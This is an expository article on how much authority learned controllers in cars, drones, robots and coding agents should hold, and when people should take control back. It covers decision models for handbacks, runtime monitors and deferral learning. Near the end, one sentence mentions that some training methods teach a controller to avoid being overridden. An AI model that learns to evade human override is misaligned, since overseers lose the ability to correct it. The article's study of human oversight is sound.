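# How much authority a learned AI controller should hold, and when people should take control back

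## What authority means when a person and a learned controller share a machine

Control engineering and human factors research, the study of how people work with machines, both examine how authority is divided between people and automatic controllers. They study who may steer a car, fly an aircraft or move a robot at a given moment, how much each party's commands count, and how control passes from one to the other. These questions are older than modern machine learning. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) addressed them for remotely operated underwater vehicles with mechanical arms. Learned controllers are newer. A controller's policy is its rule for turning measurements into commands, and a learned controller gets that rule from training on data or from trial and error, whereas an engineer writes the rule for a designed controller.

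### A car in its lane

A trained policy steers a car along a motorway at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) while a person sits in the driver's seat. A camera measures many times a second how far the car is from the middle of the lane and which way it points. The policy turns those measurements into a steering angle, the front wheels turn, the car moves, and the camera measures again. Engineers call this a feedback loop because each command affects the next measurement. A person who has stopped steering and lost track of what the car is doing is "out of the loop".

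Small errors grow quickly at this speed. A car pointing one degree off the direction of the lane drifts sideways at about half a metre per second. A car 1.8 metres wide, centred in a 3.5-metre lane, has 0.85 metres to spare on each side, so it reaches the line in about 1.6 seconds. The time budget is the time between the first sign of trouble and the moment when action comes too late, and a person has to be able to take over within it.

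### Three senses of authority

Authority is what a controller may do. Engineers use the word for three different permissions, and they are easy to confuse.

One way to limit the policy's authority is to cap its commands. Suppose the car's software lets the policy turn the front wheels by at most 0.2 degrees either way. If we ignore tyre slip, a wheel angle δ (in radians) at speed v gives a sideways acceleration of v²δ/L, where L is the distance between the axles. With L at 2.7 metres, the cap allows about 1.2 m/s², and the policy can follow only bends with a radius above roughly 770 metres. If it fails on a straight road by holding the full 0.2 degrees, the car goes from the middle of the lane to the line in about 1.2 seconds. Also capping the rate of turning, say at 0.1 degrees per second, extends that to about 2.1 seconds. Tighter caps allow more time but rule out more bends.

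Authority can also mean a weight in the combined command. Wang, Na and colleagues (2020), in *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control*, give the common formula:

u = λ·u_h + (1 − λ)·u_c

Here u_h is the person's steering command, u_c is the controller's, and λ is the person's share, a number between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 the person steers alone, and at λ = 0 the controller does. The share may stay fixed or change from moment to moment. Suppose λ is 0.3, the controller steers right by its maximum of 0.2 degrees, and the person steers 0.4 degrees to the left. Counting left as positive, the sum is 0.3 × 0.4 − 0.7 × 0.2 = −0.02, so the car still turns slightly right even though the person is steering twice as hard as the controller. To turn the car left, the person must steer more than about 0.47 degrees.

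This kind of mixing happens in software, between the steering wheel and the road wheels. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) distinguishes it from haptic shared control, in which a motor applies torque to the steering wheel while the person holds it. The person feels what the controller is doing and can push against it, and the position of the steering wheel still determines where the road wheels point.

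The remaining sense is the right to overrule. Mercier, Tessier and Dehais (2010), in *Authority sharing in human-robot systems*, divide it into rights of increasing strength. A party with access may use a resource, such as the steering, when it is free. A party with preemption may take the resource from the other party, and a party with a control guarantee cannot have it taken back. When one party gains authority, the other loses it. If both have only access, each has to wait until the other lets go. If both can preempt, they can keep taking the steering from each other indefinitely, which Mercier and colleagues consider inefficient and possibly dangerous.

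A controller can have much of one kind of authority and little of another, so there is no single answer to how much authority it has. The lane-following policy might have the whole weight, with λ at 0, but work under a tight cap and lose control as soon as the person pulls firmly on the wheel. Automatic emergency braking has the opposite profile. It adds nothing to the driver's braking for nearly the whole life of the car, but in an emergency it overrides the driver and brakes to a full stop.

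### Ability and responsibility

Ability is separate from permission. It means having the skill and resources, such as time, to perceive the situation, choose a suitable action and carry it out. Responsibility is the duty someone accepts beforehand and the blame they bear afterwards. Researchers on cooperative driving have made it a design principle that authority, ability and responsibility should match. Nobody should be responsible for more than they have the authority to control, and no person or machine should have authority beyond their ability.

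The lane-following car easily breaks this principle. A person looking at a phone still has the full right to overrule the policy, and may well be blamed for a crash, but can't steer sensibly for the next few seconds. In *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, a survey of robots and other physical systems that run on trained models, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) call for human control that is "effective rather than nominal". They point out that an emergency button is of little use to an operator without the information, training, physical access or time to use it.

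Matching authority to ability is also hard because ability changes by the minute, while designers usually fix authority in advance. For example, low sun can blind the camera, or a phone call can distract the driver. Applied strictly, the principle would take away a distracted driver's right to override at the very moment the policy might be wrong. Some designers therefore let drivers override even emergency manoeuvres that happen too fast for a driver to judge.

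### Taking turns, working together, and changing over

Sheridan and Verplank distinguished sharing control, where a person and a machine work on the same task at the same time, from trading control, where they work on it at different times. Both can happen in a single drive. In an example from de Winter and colleagues, a driver shares control of the steering with a motor that guides the wheel, and trades control of the speed with adaptive cruise control, which keeps the distance to the car ahead.

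Researchers use these terms loosely. The introduction to the review by Wang and colleagues swaps the two definitions. De Winter and colleagues complain that even specialists say "shared control" for any imperfect automation that needs a person, including systems that the person merely watches. On the stricter usage, warning systems do not share control either, because the person still decides and acts alone. The computer that stabilises an aerodynamically unstable fighter does not share control either, because the pilot could not stabilise the aircraft without it.

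A handback is any transfer of control from the learned controller to a person, and either side can start it. If the software detects that the lane markings end 300 metres ahead, it can request a handback with a time budget of ten seconds. This works only when the software detects that it has reached its limit. If the policy instead starts to follow a tar seam that resembles a lane marking, no request comes, and the person has to notice the drift and start an override with perhaps a second or two to spare. In both cases, "takeover" means the person's part, from first noticing that they need to take control until they are steering steadily by hand. Mercier and colleagues describe a worse possibility in aircraft, where the autopilot disconnects itself, the crew does not realise it, and nobody is flying.

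Their own small experiment tested a transfer in the other direction, from person to machine. Fourteen people piloted a ground robot by remote control and tried to identify targets. Mid-task, the experimenters simulated a failing battery, and the robot took over and started back to base. The operator's screen showed three signs of this: the battery icon changed from green to orange, the mode display blinked and changed from "manual" to "supervised", and the words "return to base" appeared. Four people worked out what had happened, after 6, 10, 18 and 35 seconds. The other ten never did, although the eye tracker recorded that seven of them had looked at one or two of the signs. The experiment had one scenario and no comparison with a better display, so the proportion means little outside that laboratory. It does establish that a person can keep steering as before after the software has taken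 control, even when the screen shows the change.

### Levels of automation

Engineers and regulators often describe authority as a single level. Sheridan and Verplank proposed the best-known early scale. The later *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) covers which functions of a system to automate as well as how far to automate them. For road vehicles, the usual reference is *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineering standards body SAE International.

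| Scale | What it grades | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | The division of work between person and computer as a whole | Ten, from complete human control to complete computer control |
| Parasuraman and colleagues | Four functions separately: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, acting | A level from low to high for each function |
| SAE International | Who performs the driving task, and who steps in when the automation cannot continue | Six: 0 none, 1 driver assistance, 2 partial, 3 conditional, 4 high, 5 full |

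SAE Update (2021), the organisation's periodical, calls Levels 1 and 2 "driver support systems" and Levels 3 to 5 "automated driving systems". Handbacks matter most at Level 3, because the automation does all the driving but relies on a person to take over when asked. Level 3 is also the most disputed level. A journal editorial by Flemisch, Abbink and Itoh summarises a critique by Inagaki and Sheridan, who find that the definition of Level 3, or conditional automation, carries risks for drivers and manufacturers.

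A car's SAE level doesn't show which function the machine performs. A car that steers while the person works the pedals is at Level 1, and so is a car that keeps its speed and distance while the person steers. Those two drivers have different things to watch and different skills to keep in practice. The level also leaves out the cap, the weight and, in one case, the right to overrule. SAE International excludes automatic emergency braking, which can override the driver outright, because it intervenes only for a moment and does no part of the driving on a sustained basis.

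The SAE levels describe the roles that the design assigns for whichever feature is switched on, not how people behave. A driver who stops watching the road under Level 1 cruise control is neglecting the role of driver but, in SAE's terms, still has it. The separate scales of Parasuraman and colleagues distinguish a car that measures its lane position and displays it from one that also acts on the measurement, but they do not show who is paying attention.

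### What changes when the controller is learned

A learned policy and a designed control law do the same job in a feedback loop, which is to turn a measurement into a command. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) matches the two fields' vocabularies term by term, pairing "control law" in control engineering with "policy" in reinforcement learning (training by reward and penalty). The two differ in what people can know about the rule that links the measurement to the command.

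An engineer might write the law for the lane-following car as δ = −(k₁y + k₂ψ), where y is the distance from the middle of the lane, ψ is the angle between car and lane, and k₁ and k₂ are constants that the engineer picks. For small angles and gripping tyres, the motion of the car then obeys

y″ + (v·k₂/L)·y′ + (v²·k₁/L)·y = 0

in which y′ is the sideways speed and y″ the sideways acceleration. This is the equation of a damped spring. With both constants positive, any offset dies away. The engineer can also list the conditions behind that result: the angles are small, the tyres grip, the steering responds without much delay, and the camera reports y correctly. When one of them fails, it is clear that the guarantee has gone.

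A neural network trained to turn camera images into steering angles comes with no such list. Its designers can print every weight, but Hobbs and Li note that the weights combine in such complex ways that the network is in effect a black box to the person using it. Designers instead have a record of the conditions in which they trained and tested the network, and its actual limits may differ from those conditions. The contrast is not absolute, since a designed steering law often depends on a learned vision system to supply y, and Hobbs and Li also class human controllers as black boxes.

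A controller can also look competent while it is failing. At roadworks where the old lane markings are still visible, a policy may follow them smoothly and steadily into the closed lane. The steering wheel moves as it did during the previous hour of safe driving, so the person gets no warning from its motion. Yang and colleagues warn that high average success in tests may also hide rare, severe failures, and they want evaluators to count "unsafe success", a task completed by breaking a safety constraint, separately from safe success.

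A software update that retrains the policy can also change how it behaves in situations that nobody meant to alter. Yang and colleagues list fine-tuning and replacing the model among the changes that can invalidate an earlier claim of trustworthiness without any obvious failure, and they would not deploy an update merely because it raises average performance. The driver's knowledge goes out of date too. Someone who has learned over a year that the car drifts wide on left-hand bends may be watching for the wrong thing after an update.

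Because nobody can state a learned controller's ability exactly, it is difficult to match its authority to that ability. One response, used by Yang and colleagues, is to let the model propose actions and have the rest of the system determine whether they may go ahead. At the lowest level of their scale that supports any claim of trustworthiness, independent limits on speed, force and workspace restrict what the software can physically do. The 0.2-degree cap on the lane-following car is such a limit. Its effect on the worst sideways acceleration can be calculated from the car's speed and wheelbase, whatever the network has learned. But a cap restricts good and bad commands alike, and even with both caps in place, a wrong command takes the car to the line in about two seconds unless a person or other software intervenes.

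## Decision models of who should be in control

Decision theory compares choices by their expected loss, which is the sum of each possible outcome's loss multiplied by its probability. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000) used this method in *Human versus automation in responding to failures* to decide whether a person or a machine should watch for failures. Their criterion depends on how often each of them misses a failure or raises a false alarm, the losses or gains from right and wrong decisions, and how common failures are.

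The failure rate can determine whether a person or a runtime monitor (software that watches the controller) is the better choice for detecting failures. Suppose a missed failure counts as a loss of 100, a false alarm counts as a loss of 1, and one minute of driving in a thousand contains a failure. An attentive person misses 20% of failures and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of the other minutes. The monitor misses 5% of failures but raises a false alarm in 2% of the other minutes. The expected loss per minute is then 0.021 for the person and 0.025 for the monitor, so the person is slightly better despite missing four times as many failures. If one minute in a hundred contains a failure, the expected loss is 0.20 for the person and 0.07 for the monitor, so the monitor is better.

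### A threshold for handing back control

The same arithmetic gives a rule for handbacks. Suppose that leaving a failing controller in charge costs 100, and that a handback costs 5 for the interruption plus a 10% chance that the person errs, also at a cost of 100. If the controller is failing with probability q, the two choices cost:

leave the controller in charge: 100·q

hand back control: 5 + 0.10 × 100 = 15

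Handing control back to a person gives a lower expected loss when q exceeds 0.15. The threshold is s/C + e, where s is the loss from the interruption, C the loss from a failure and e the probability that the person errs. Each extra percentage point of human error raises the threshold by one point, so if haste raises human error to 30%, the threshold becomes 0.35. Time pressure can therefore be a reason not to hand control to a person, although experiments are needed to measure how much haste raises error.

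This causes a problem when evidence of a failure builds up gradually. In the invented example below, the controller looks worse as the car approaches a hazard, but the person also becomes less likely to take over successfully.

| Time left | Probability that the controller is failing | Probability that the person errs | Cost of leaving the controller in charge | Cost of a handback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
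| 10 seconds | 10% | 10% | 10 | 15 |
| 5 seconds | 20% | 18% | 20 | 23 |
| 2 seconds | 30% | 30% | 30 | 35 |

The probability of failure triples, yet handing control back never has the lower expected loss. A designer can have the system hand control back earlier, on weaker evidence, and accept more needless handbacks. Another option is a fallback controller, a simpler, verified automatic controller that might, for instance, stop the car in its lane. If stopping carries a loss of 20 and a 5% chance of going wrong, which adds a loss of 100, its expected loss is 25, lower than for either alternative with two seconds left.

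For a learned controller, q is hard to know. Take the runtime monitor from the first example, which catches 95% of failures and raises false alarms 2% of the time. If one minute in a thousand contains a failure, the probability that the controller is failing after an alarm is only about 4.5%, well below the threshold of 15%. A second alarm would raise that to 69% if the monitor's errors were independent. But successive camera frames show nearly the same scene, so a monitor that is wrong about one frame will often be wrong about the next. Some controllers learn when to ask for help instead of relying on a hand-set threshold, but they also need a good estimate of how likely they are to fail.

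The rule also assumes that the person errs equally often whether or not the controller is failing. That is optimistic, because controllers tend to fail in situations that are also hard for people.

### Taking control without consent

Passing control from person to machine is more contentious than the reverse, because the machine may have to act before the person agrees. Advocates of human-centred automation, an approach to designing work that people and machines do together, usually hold that "the human must have final authority over the automation". Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) reply in *Authority and responsibility in human–machine systems* that whether this is correct depends on the context. They use probability theory to defend what they call machine-initiated trading of authority, in which the machine takes control on its own initiative.

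A small calculation illustrates this type of argument. A machine detects a possible danger, which is real with probability b. If the machine does nothing, the driver responds in time with probability r. We assign a loss of 100 to a crash and 10 to a needless intervention. We also assume the machine's intervention always prevents the crash.

leave it to the driver: 100·b·(1 − r)

intervene without consent: 10·(1 − b)

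The machine should intervene once b exceeds about 0.17 if the driver has an even chance of responding in time, or about 0.67 if the driver has a 95% chance. The case for acting without consent therefore depends mostly on how likely the driver is to respond too late, and in the lane-following car there is hardly time to ask.

The calculation is valid only if the machine's estimate of b is about right, the intervention works, and a needless intervention is much less harmful than a crash. The last condition may not hold for sudden braking on a motorway with a lorry close behind.

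The principle of final human authority rests on different premises. A person may know something the sensors do not register, for example that a police officer is waving traffic across the line. Designers cannot foresee every situation, so the machine's estimate of b may be least accurate in the most unusual ones. A driver who is responsible for the outcome should also have the authority to determine it. The argument about unforeseen situations applies especially to learned controllers, whose confidence may be unreliable outside their training conditions.

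The two positions are partly compatible. Under Mercier and colleagues' distinction between preemption and a control guarantee, a machine can have the right to take the steering without having the right to keep it. The driver can then override the machine, but will sometimes cancel an intervention that was correct. This compromise works for a car that slows down because it misreads a road sign. It does little for an emergency stop that is over within a second, because the driver has no time to override it. The designer then has to choose between the two principles, and the probabilities above are relevant to that choice.

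### How long to wait for a person

A handback can involve more than one decision. Researchers on adjustable autonomy study systems that change their own degree of independence while they work. In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2002), Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe proposed transfer-of-control strategies, which plan a sequence of transfers in advance and can include steps that allow more time for a decision. For example, a car might ask the driver to take over, slow down to give the driver more time, and stop at the roadside if the driver doesn't respond.

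The main question in such a plan is how long to wait. A simple rule is to keep waiting as long as the chance per second of getting an answer, multiplied by the answer's value, exceeds the loss from another second's delay. If an answer is worth 10 units and has a 20% chance of arriving in the next second, the expected gain from waiting that second is 2 units. Waiting makes sense if the delay loses 1 unit per second, as it might when the hazard is far away, but not if it loses 4.

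A drone's radio link can delay its remote pilot's commands by 0.2 to 10 seconds. When another aircraft approaches, the drone can either hold its course and wait for the pilot or let its onboard collision-avoidance system manoeuvre. In *Dynamic Control Allocation between Onboard and Delayed Remote Control*, Tabassum and Bai (2021) calculated in advance how long the drone could wait in each situation. They used a Markov decision process, a model in which the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current situation and the chosen action.

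Their model gives an evasive manoeuvre a reward of zero. Waiting for the pilot earns a positive reward if the aircraft are due to pass more than 1,220 metres apart horizontally or are more than 122 metres apart vertically, and a negative reward otherwise. In most situations the calculated wait is between 5 and 10 seconds. In flight, the software waits if the map allows at least 4 seconds and the software predicts no loss of safe separation. Otherwise it gives control to the onboard system. If a pilot's command arrives late and is no longer safe, the software looks for a safe manoeuvre in the same direction or, if there is none, in the same plane.

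Tabassum and Bai compared a drone that can wait when a pilot's command is missing with one that always gives control to the onboard system when this happens. They simulated 10,000 encounters, using a mathematical model of a pilot to give the commands. Under varying delays, waiting reduced transfers to the onboard system from 87,153 to 10,278 and increased the number of pilot commands received by 16%. None of the simulations with waiting ended in a near mid-air collision.

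Tabassum and Bai report, however, that waiting slightly raised the share of sampled flight points at which the aircraft had lost safe separation, from about 1.6 to 1.9 in 10,000. They convert these shares into rates per flight hour and place both in the "remote" category of an aviation safety handbook. But they divide each share by the total hours simulated, so a longer simulation would by itself produce a lower rate. Their comparison between the two designs still holds, but this calculation can't support the "remote" label.

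The model also assumes part of its answer, because its reward for waiting builds in a preference for the pilot's involvement without comparing the pilot's skill with the onboard system's. The simulations therefore show that the drone could respect this preference with little loss of simulated safety, but they do not test whether the pilot should be in control.

### Switching back and forth

Over a longer task, control may change hands several times, and each handback affects the cost of later ones. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) models this with a framework called Flip-Team. The framework has two modes, one with the person in control and one with the machine in control, and each has its own running cost. The two parties trade control in discrete time steps. Switching adds a cost of *h* for the person, who has to redirect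 attention, and *a* for the machine.

The person has more authority than the machine. The machine gets control from the person only if both agree. A handback to the person is certain if both agree to it. The person can also override without a request from the machine, and then the transfer happens with probability p, the "override propensity".

The switching rule follows from comparing costs. Let D be how much more the rest of the task would cost under the machine than under the person. Compared with leaving the machine in control, the two alternatives change the expected cost by:

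override without a request: h − p·D

agreed handback: h + a − D

An override is better than leaving the machine in control when D is above h/p, and better than an agreed handback when D is below a/(1 − p). Both conditions can hold only if p is above h/(h + a), which is 0.6 when h = 0.3 and a = 0.2. With those values and p = 0.7, an override is the best of the three options when D is between 0.43 and 0.67, and an agreed handback is better when D is above 0.67.

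For reluctant operators, the published rule can leave the machine in control when an agreed handback would be better. With p = 0.4, the rule leaves the machine in control until D reaches h/p, which is 0.75, but an agreed handback is better as soon as D exceeds h + a, which is 0.5. The proof, in a companion paper to *Flip-Team* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026), never compares those two options directly. The problem affects the operators for whom a request from the machine would be most useful, since they are unlikely to step in without one.

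In the first paper, p is the likelihood that the person uses the right to override, and in the companion paper it is the probability that an attempt to override succeeds. The formulas are the same, but the remedies for a low p differ. An alert might help a person who does not try, while a person whose attempts fail needs better controls. The formulas suit the second meaning better, because they count the full cost h even when no transfer takes place, and a person who never reaches for the controls does not incur it. If the model counted h only for transfers that happen, an override would beat leaving the machine in control whenever D exceeded h, and the threshold on p would disappear.

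Banik and Hovakimyan tested the rule on a simulated drone that descends to a target height in 30 steps of 0.1 seconds each. The "human" is a feedback law that corrects errors quickly at a high cost, and the machine's law corrects them more slowly at a lower cost. They set p to 0.3 at the start, 0.7 in the middle and 0.4 near the end, and averaged the costs over 1,000 random starting states.

| Rule | Total cost | Switches per run | Time under human control |
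|---|---|---|---|
| Flip-Team | 40.5 | 1.8 | 56% |
| Always human | 43.2 | 0 | 100% |
| Always machine | 45.6 | 0 | 0% |
| Human takes over when the tracking error is large | 55.3 | 0.92 | 41% |

Flip-Team thus saves 6% compared with permanent human control and 11% compared with permanent machine control. In their conclusion, Banik and Hovakimyan put the savings at 35% and 47%, which contradicts their own table. Switching on tracking error did worse than never switching, which they attribute to unnecessary transitions. But that rule switched only about half as often as Flip-Team, so the number of switches can't explain the result, though their timing might.

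All the humans in these tests are simulated, and they take control unusually quickly. The whole descent lasts three seconds, and the simulated person goes to full control from one step to the next.

The companion paper has a more familiar example, a car that keeps to its lane at 15 metres per second. Banik and Hovakimyan compare upper limits on the cost. Flip-Team's limit is about 19% below that of permanent machine control but only about 1% below that of permanent human control. With the switching costs used here, the threshold for p is 0.67, and they set p to 0.6, so an override without a request is never worthwhile and the example doesn't test overriding.

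In real use, somebody would have to estimate p. Banik and Hovakimyan propose counting how often the operator overrides the machine, out of all the moments when it is in control and has not requested a handback, and alerting the operator if the estimate falls below the threshold. But a low estimate can mean either that the operator is inattentive or that the machine is doing well, so an operator who rightly leaves a good controller alone would receive more alerts.

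The costs under each mode are also often unknown when the controller is learned. *Shared Autonomy*, an undated demonstration abstract by Banik and Hovakimyan, describes an extension in which neural networks estimate these costs from interaction data. It reports that the learned switching rules did better than fixed authority in preliminary tests, but gives no figures.

### Errors that lead to more errors

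On a long computer task, an AI agent's recent mistakes may be a sign that it will make more, but Flip-Team does not use them this way. If a coding agent misreads a failed test and edits the wrong file, for example, the result of that edit can mislead it again. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) builds a model around this possibility. Like Flip-Team, the model has two modes, one in which the agent works autonomously and one in which a person directs the work with the agent's help.

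The model has three main quantities. The incident rate is the expected number of errors per unit of time. Checking effort, c, is a number from 0 to 1 that describes how thoroughly the person examines the agent's work. The switching rate determines how soon control is likely to change. In their simulations the incident rate is:

λ = μ + (1 − c)·H

Here μ is a constant background rate, and H adds up the influence of past errors, which fades with time. Statisticians call this a Hawkes process. The strength of the influence is called the "excitation", and when it is high, one error makes another much more likely. Errors are either false beliefs about the project or invalid actions, and each type can raise the rate of the other.

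Checking reduces only the part of the error rate that comes from past errors, so the errors a supervisor can prevent in the simulations are mostly follow-up errors. The background rates add up to 0.6 errors per unit of time, and a run lasts 8 units, so an average of 4.8 errors occur even with perfect checking. Across all the tested settings, the average ranges from 4.9 to 6.2 errors.

The supervisor also controls only the rate of a takeover, ν, not its exact moment. Control changes within a time t with probability 1 − exp(−νt), so a higher rate means a shorter average wait. With full knowledge of the model, the best rate is (G − 0.2)/0.3, where G is the expected gain from being in the other mode and 0.2 is the penalty for a switch. The rate must stay between 0 and 4. If G is 0.8, the best rate is 2 and the average wait is half a unit of time. Even at the maximum rate, there is a 37% chance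 that control has not changed after a quarter of a unit. Yan and colleagues say that the model describes sustained supervision and leaves out the immediate override that critical incidents may need.

#### Evidence from coding agents

Yan and colleagues examined records of coding agents working on five software projects to find out whether past errors help predict later ones. In one session, an agent tried to read a file from the wrong location, although an earlier search had found the right one. Three minutes later, it reported that a setup step was missing, although it had inspected code that contained the step. The researchers fitted one model with a memory of past errors and one without, then tested both on 78 sessions not used for fitting, which contained 52 incidents.

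The model with memory predicted the timing of the incidents better, by 10.0 units of log-likelihood (90% interval 3.0 to 17.6). This averages to a factor of about 1.2 in likelihood for each of the 52 incidents. The model with memory also did better on a second dataset of 950 benchmark runs, which had 270 failures in 9,017 decisions.

The 78 coding-agent sessions provide less evidence than their number suggests, because only 8 had more than one error and only 23 incidents came after an earlier one. Memory did not help predict the other incidents, and the model could lower its score by predicting follow-up errors that never came. The improvement appeared in four of the five projects, but on an earlier, smaller test set of 26 sessions, its 95% interval included zero. Yan and colleagues call the analysis exploratory because they had already explored the data and several versions of the model.

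An error can also predict later ones without causing them. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that hidden task difficulty can produce clusters of errors, even if none leads to the next. This matters for the decision to take over, because catching the first error prevents others only if it would have caused them. If the task is simply hard, catching the first error fixes that error alone, and a person who takes over faces the same difficulty.

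#### What the simulated supervisor did

Yan and colleagues then trained a policy by reinforcement learning to choose the checking effort, the switching rate and, in the human-directed mode, the work itself. The policy's score increases with the quality of the project and decreases with operating costs, risk and switching. It also depends on who is in control at the start.

| Policy | Score, agent in control at the start | Score, person in control at the start |
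|---|---|---|
| Approximate optimum with full information | −93.3 | −94.2 |
| Learned policy with memory of errors | −93.6 | −94.7 |
| Learned policy without this memory | −95.0 | −97.2 |
| Agent always in control | −98.1 | – |
| Person always in control | – | −96.0 |

When the person started in control, the policy without the memory did worse than leaving the person in control throughout. Both learned policies had the total number of errors so far, so the memory helped by adding information about how recent the errors were. The margins come from single training runs, and the published intervals don't include variation between training runs.

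How long the person held control depended strongly on the excitation. When the agent started in control, the person held control for 0.9% of the time at half the standard excitation, 46.4% at the standard level and 73.6% at one and a half times that level. The average number of errors fell slightly as the excitation rose, from 5.6 to 5.1, because the person spent more time checking. An organisation that judged the agent only by its error count could conclude that the agent was safest where it needed the most supervision.

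The fixed cost of the person's time mattered about as much. Raising it from 0.75 to 1.25 times the standard value cut the human share from 76.0% to 13.7% and raised the probability of a burst of at least three errors within one unit of time from 37% to 57%. Higher switching fees tended to keep whoever started in control there. Doubling the fee raised the human share from 58% to 82% when the person started in control, but lowered it from 46% to 43% when the agent did.

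These results assume that the supervisor learns of each error when it happens, and that checking weakens the error's influence on later work. The logs can't show that the first assumption holds, because reviewers labelled the errors afterwards, sometimes using evidence that appeared only later. Yan and colleagues accept that delays could let errors accumulate before a takeover, which might make continuous supervision more valuable. For the second assumption, they cite experiments in which outside feedback helped language models repair code, with gains that depended on the quality of the feedback.

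The person in the model is also idealised. The learned policy chooses the person's work and checking effort, and the person carries out both immediately, without needing to catch up on what the agent has been doing. A real supervisor who had not followed the agent's work for an hour would first have to read the code.

### Directions without magnitudes

Designers can use models like these to see which quantities affect the decision and in which direction. More human error in a takeover raises the threshold for handing back control, and a larger switching penalty favours whoever is already in control. The models can also be used to find the value at which the decision changes. In the first handback example, with a 20% chance that the controller is failing, the decision changes when human error passes 15%.

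These models cannot supply that number. Tabassum and Bai's simulated pilot comes from a model of pilots' decisions in three experimental set-ups, but Banik and Hovakimyan chose the override propensities by hand, and Yan and colleagues did the same with the costs and effects of supervision. These choices matter because a modest change in the price of human time moved the person from doing most of the work to doing very little of it. Researchers would have to measure how likely people doing the task are to make errors under time pressure, how long they take to notice a problem and how much checking actually helps.

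## Controllers that learn when to ask for help, and whether they accept being overridden

In the handback examples above, a designer supplied the probabilities that the controller would fail and that the person would err. A controller can also learn these probabilities from records of how it and people have performed, and some controllers adjust how independently they act after every approval or override. Learning from overrides is risky because some training methods teach a controller to avoid being overridden.

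### Learning to defer

Machine learning researchers call the simplest version "learning to defer". Madras and colleagues introduced it in 2018, according to *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025). It covers single decisions, such as whether a shape ahead of the car is a pedestrian. The system either answers or passes the case to an expert.

*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) trains two functions together. A classifier predicts the answer, and a "rejector" assigns each case to the classifier or the expert. Each training example contains the input, the correct answer and the expert's answer. The loss is 1 if the resulting answer is wrong and 0 otherwise, so the best rejector defers to the expert whenever the expert is more likely than the classifier to be right.

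A classifier should defer when a person is more likely to be right, which is different from deferring whenever its own confidence is low. In fog, the classifier might be right 70% of the time and a person only 60%, so the classifier should decide. At an unusual temporary sign, the classifier might be right 90% of the time and a person 99%, so the person should decide. A rule that defers whenever the classifier's confidence is below 80% gets both cases wrong.

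The 0-or-1 loss is hard to train on, because a small change to a network's weights usually leaves it unchanged and so gives no hint of which way to adjust them. Mozannar and Sontag replace it with a smooth substitute that treats "defer" as one more possible answer. The network assigns a probability p to every answer, including "defer", and training minimises:

−log p(correct answer) − m·log p(defer)

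Here m is 1 if the expert was right on that example and 0 if not, so training raises the probability of deferring on the kinds of input that the expert handles well. Mozannar and Sontag prove that the substitute is "consistent", meaning that minimising it also yields the best deferral rule, given unlimited data and a flexible enough model. Real networks are less flexible than that, and *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* points out that minimising such a loss may not find a classifier and rejector that together make no errors, even if the chosen type of network could produce them.

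The expert's recorded answers are a weak guide to how people perform after a handback, because they normally come from people who were looking at the case. A driver who has not watched the road for ten minutes will make more errors, so a rejector trained on attentive people will hand over too often.

### Novelty and risk

Learning to defer treats each decision separately, so it does not suit a feedback loop or account for the burden of switching control. The system also needs a rule for when the person gives control back. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) addresses these problems for robots that learn by copying people. Such a robot makes small errors that take it into positions the demonstrations never covered, where it makes larger ones. A person can correct it, but would have to watch it all the time to know when. With ThriftyDAgger, the robot asks the person to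 take over if the situation fails either of two tests.

The novelty test uses several versions of the policy, each trained on a different random sample of the demonstrations. Their commands are similar in familiar positions but tend to differ in unfamiliar ones, so the test uses the variance of the commands to measure novelty.

The risk test covers familiar positions where a small mistake can cause failure, such as when a robot has to thread a ring over a cylinder. Another network estimates the probability that the robot will reach its goal, and risk is 1 minus that estimate. The estimate gives less weight to successes that are further away. With a discount of 1% per step, certain success 70 steps away has a value of only about 0.5, so the early part of a long task can look risky even when nothing is wrong.

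The person sets a budget for help requests, such as 1% of time steps, and the software sets each threshold at the value that 1% of past states exceeded. The robot regains control when its proposed command is close to the person's and its risk is below the median of past values. This condition is stricter than the one for requesting help, so control switches back and forth less often.

Hoque and colleagues tested the method on a simulated ring-and-cylinder task. They compared it with SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger, in which the robot asks for help when it predicts that its command would differ from the person's, and with HG-DAgger, in which the person decides when to step in.

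| Method | Successes without help, of 100 | Successes with help available, of 20 | Human actions per training episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 24 | 17 | 19.8 |
| LazyDAgger | 48 | 11 | 13.2 |
| HG-DAgger | 57 | 20 | 20.3 |
| ThriftyDAgger without the novelty test | 49 | 12 | 35.1 |
| ThriftyDAgger without the risk test | 49 | 18 | 7.8 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 73 | 20 | 43.6 |

ThriftyDAgger also received more than twice as many human actions per episode as HG-DAgger, so part of its advantage may come from the extra teaching. Teaching can't explain all of it, because the version without the novelty test received nearly as much and did no better than LazyDAgger. ThriftyDAgger also exceeded its 1% budget for requests. Novelty triggered a switch in 1.15% of time steps and risk in 0.79%, almost 2% in total, though Hoque and colleagues describe the rates as approximately within the budget.

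In another experiment, ten people each supervised three simulated robots while playing a card-matching game. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks and the players found 33.0 pairs, compared with 5.1 tasks and 20.9 pairs with LazyDAgger. People using HG-DAgger had no card game and watched the robots throughout, yet their robots also completed only 5.1 tasks. The difference was smaller on a real surgical robot that had to route a cable around pegs. Without help, it succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts with ThriftyDAgger and 10 with HG-DAgger.

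In all these experiments, a robot that needed help could stand still until the person was ready. In the three-robot study, the average wait was 26 time steps. A car at motorway speed cannot wait like that, so good timing in these tasks doesn't show that the same tests would trigger a request for help early enough on the road.

### Earning autonomy from approvals and overrides

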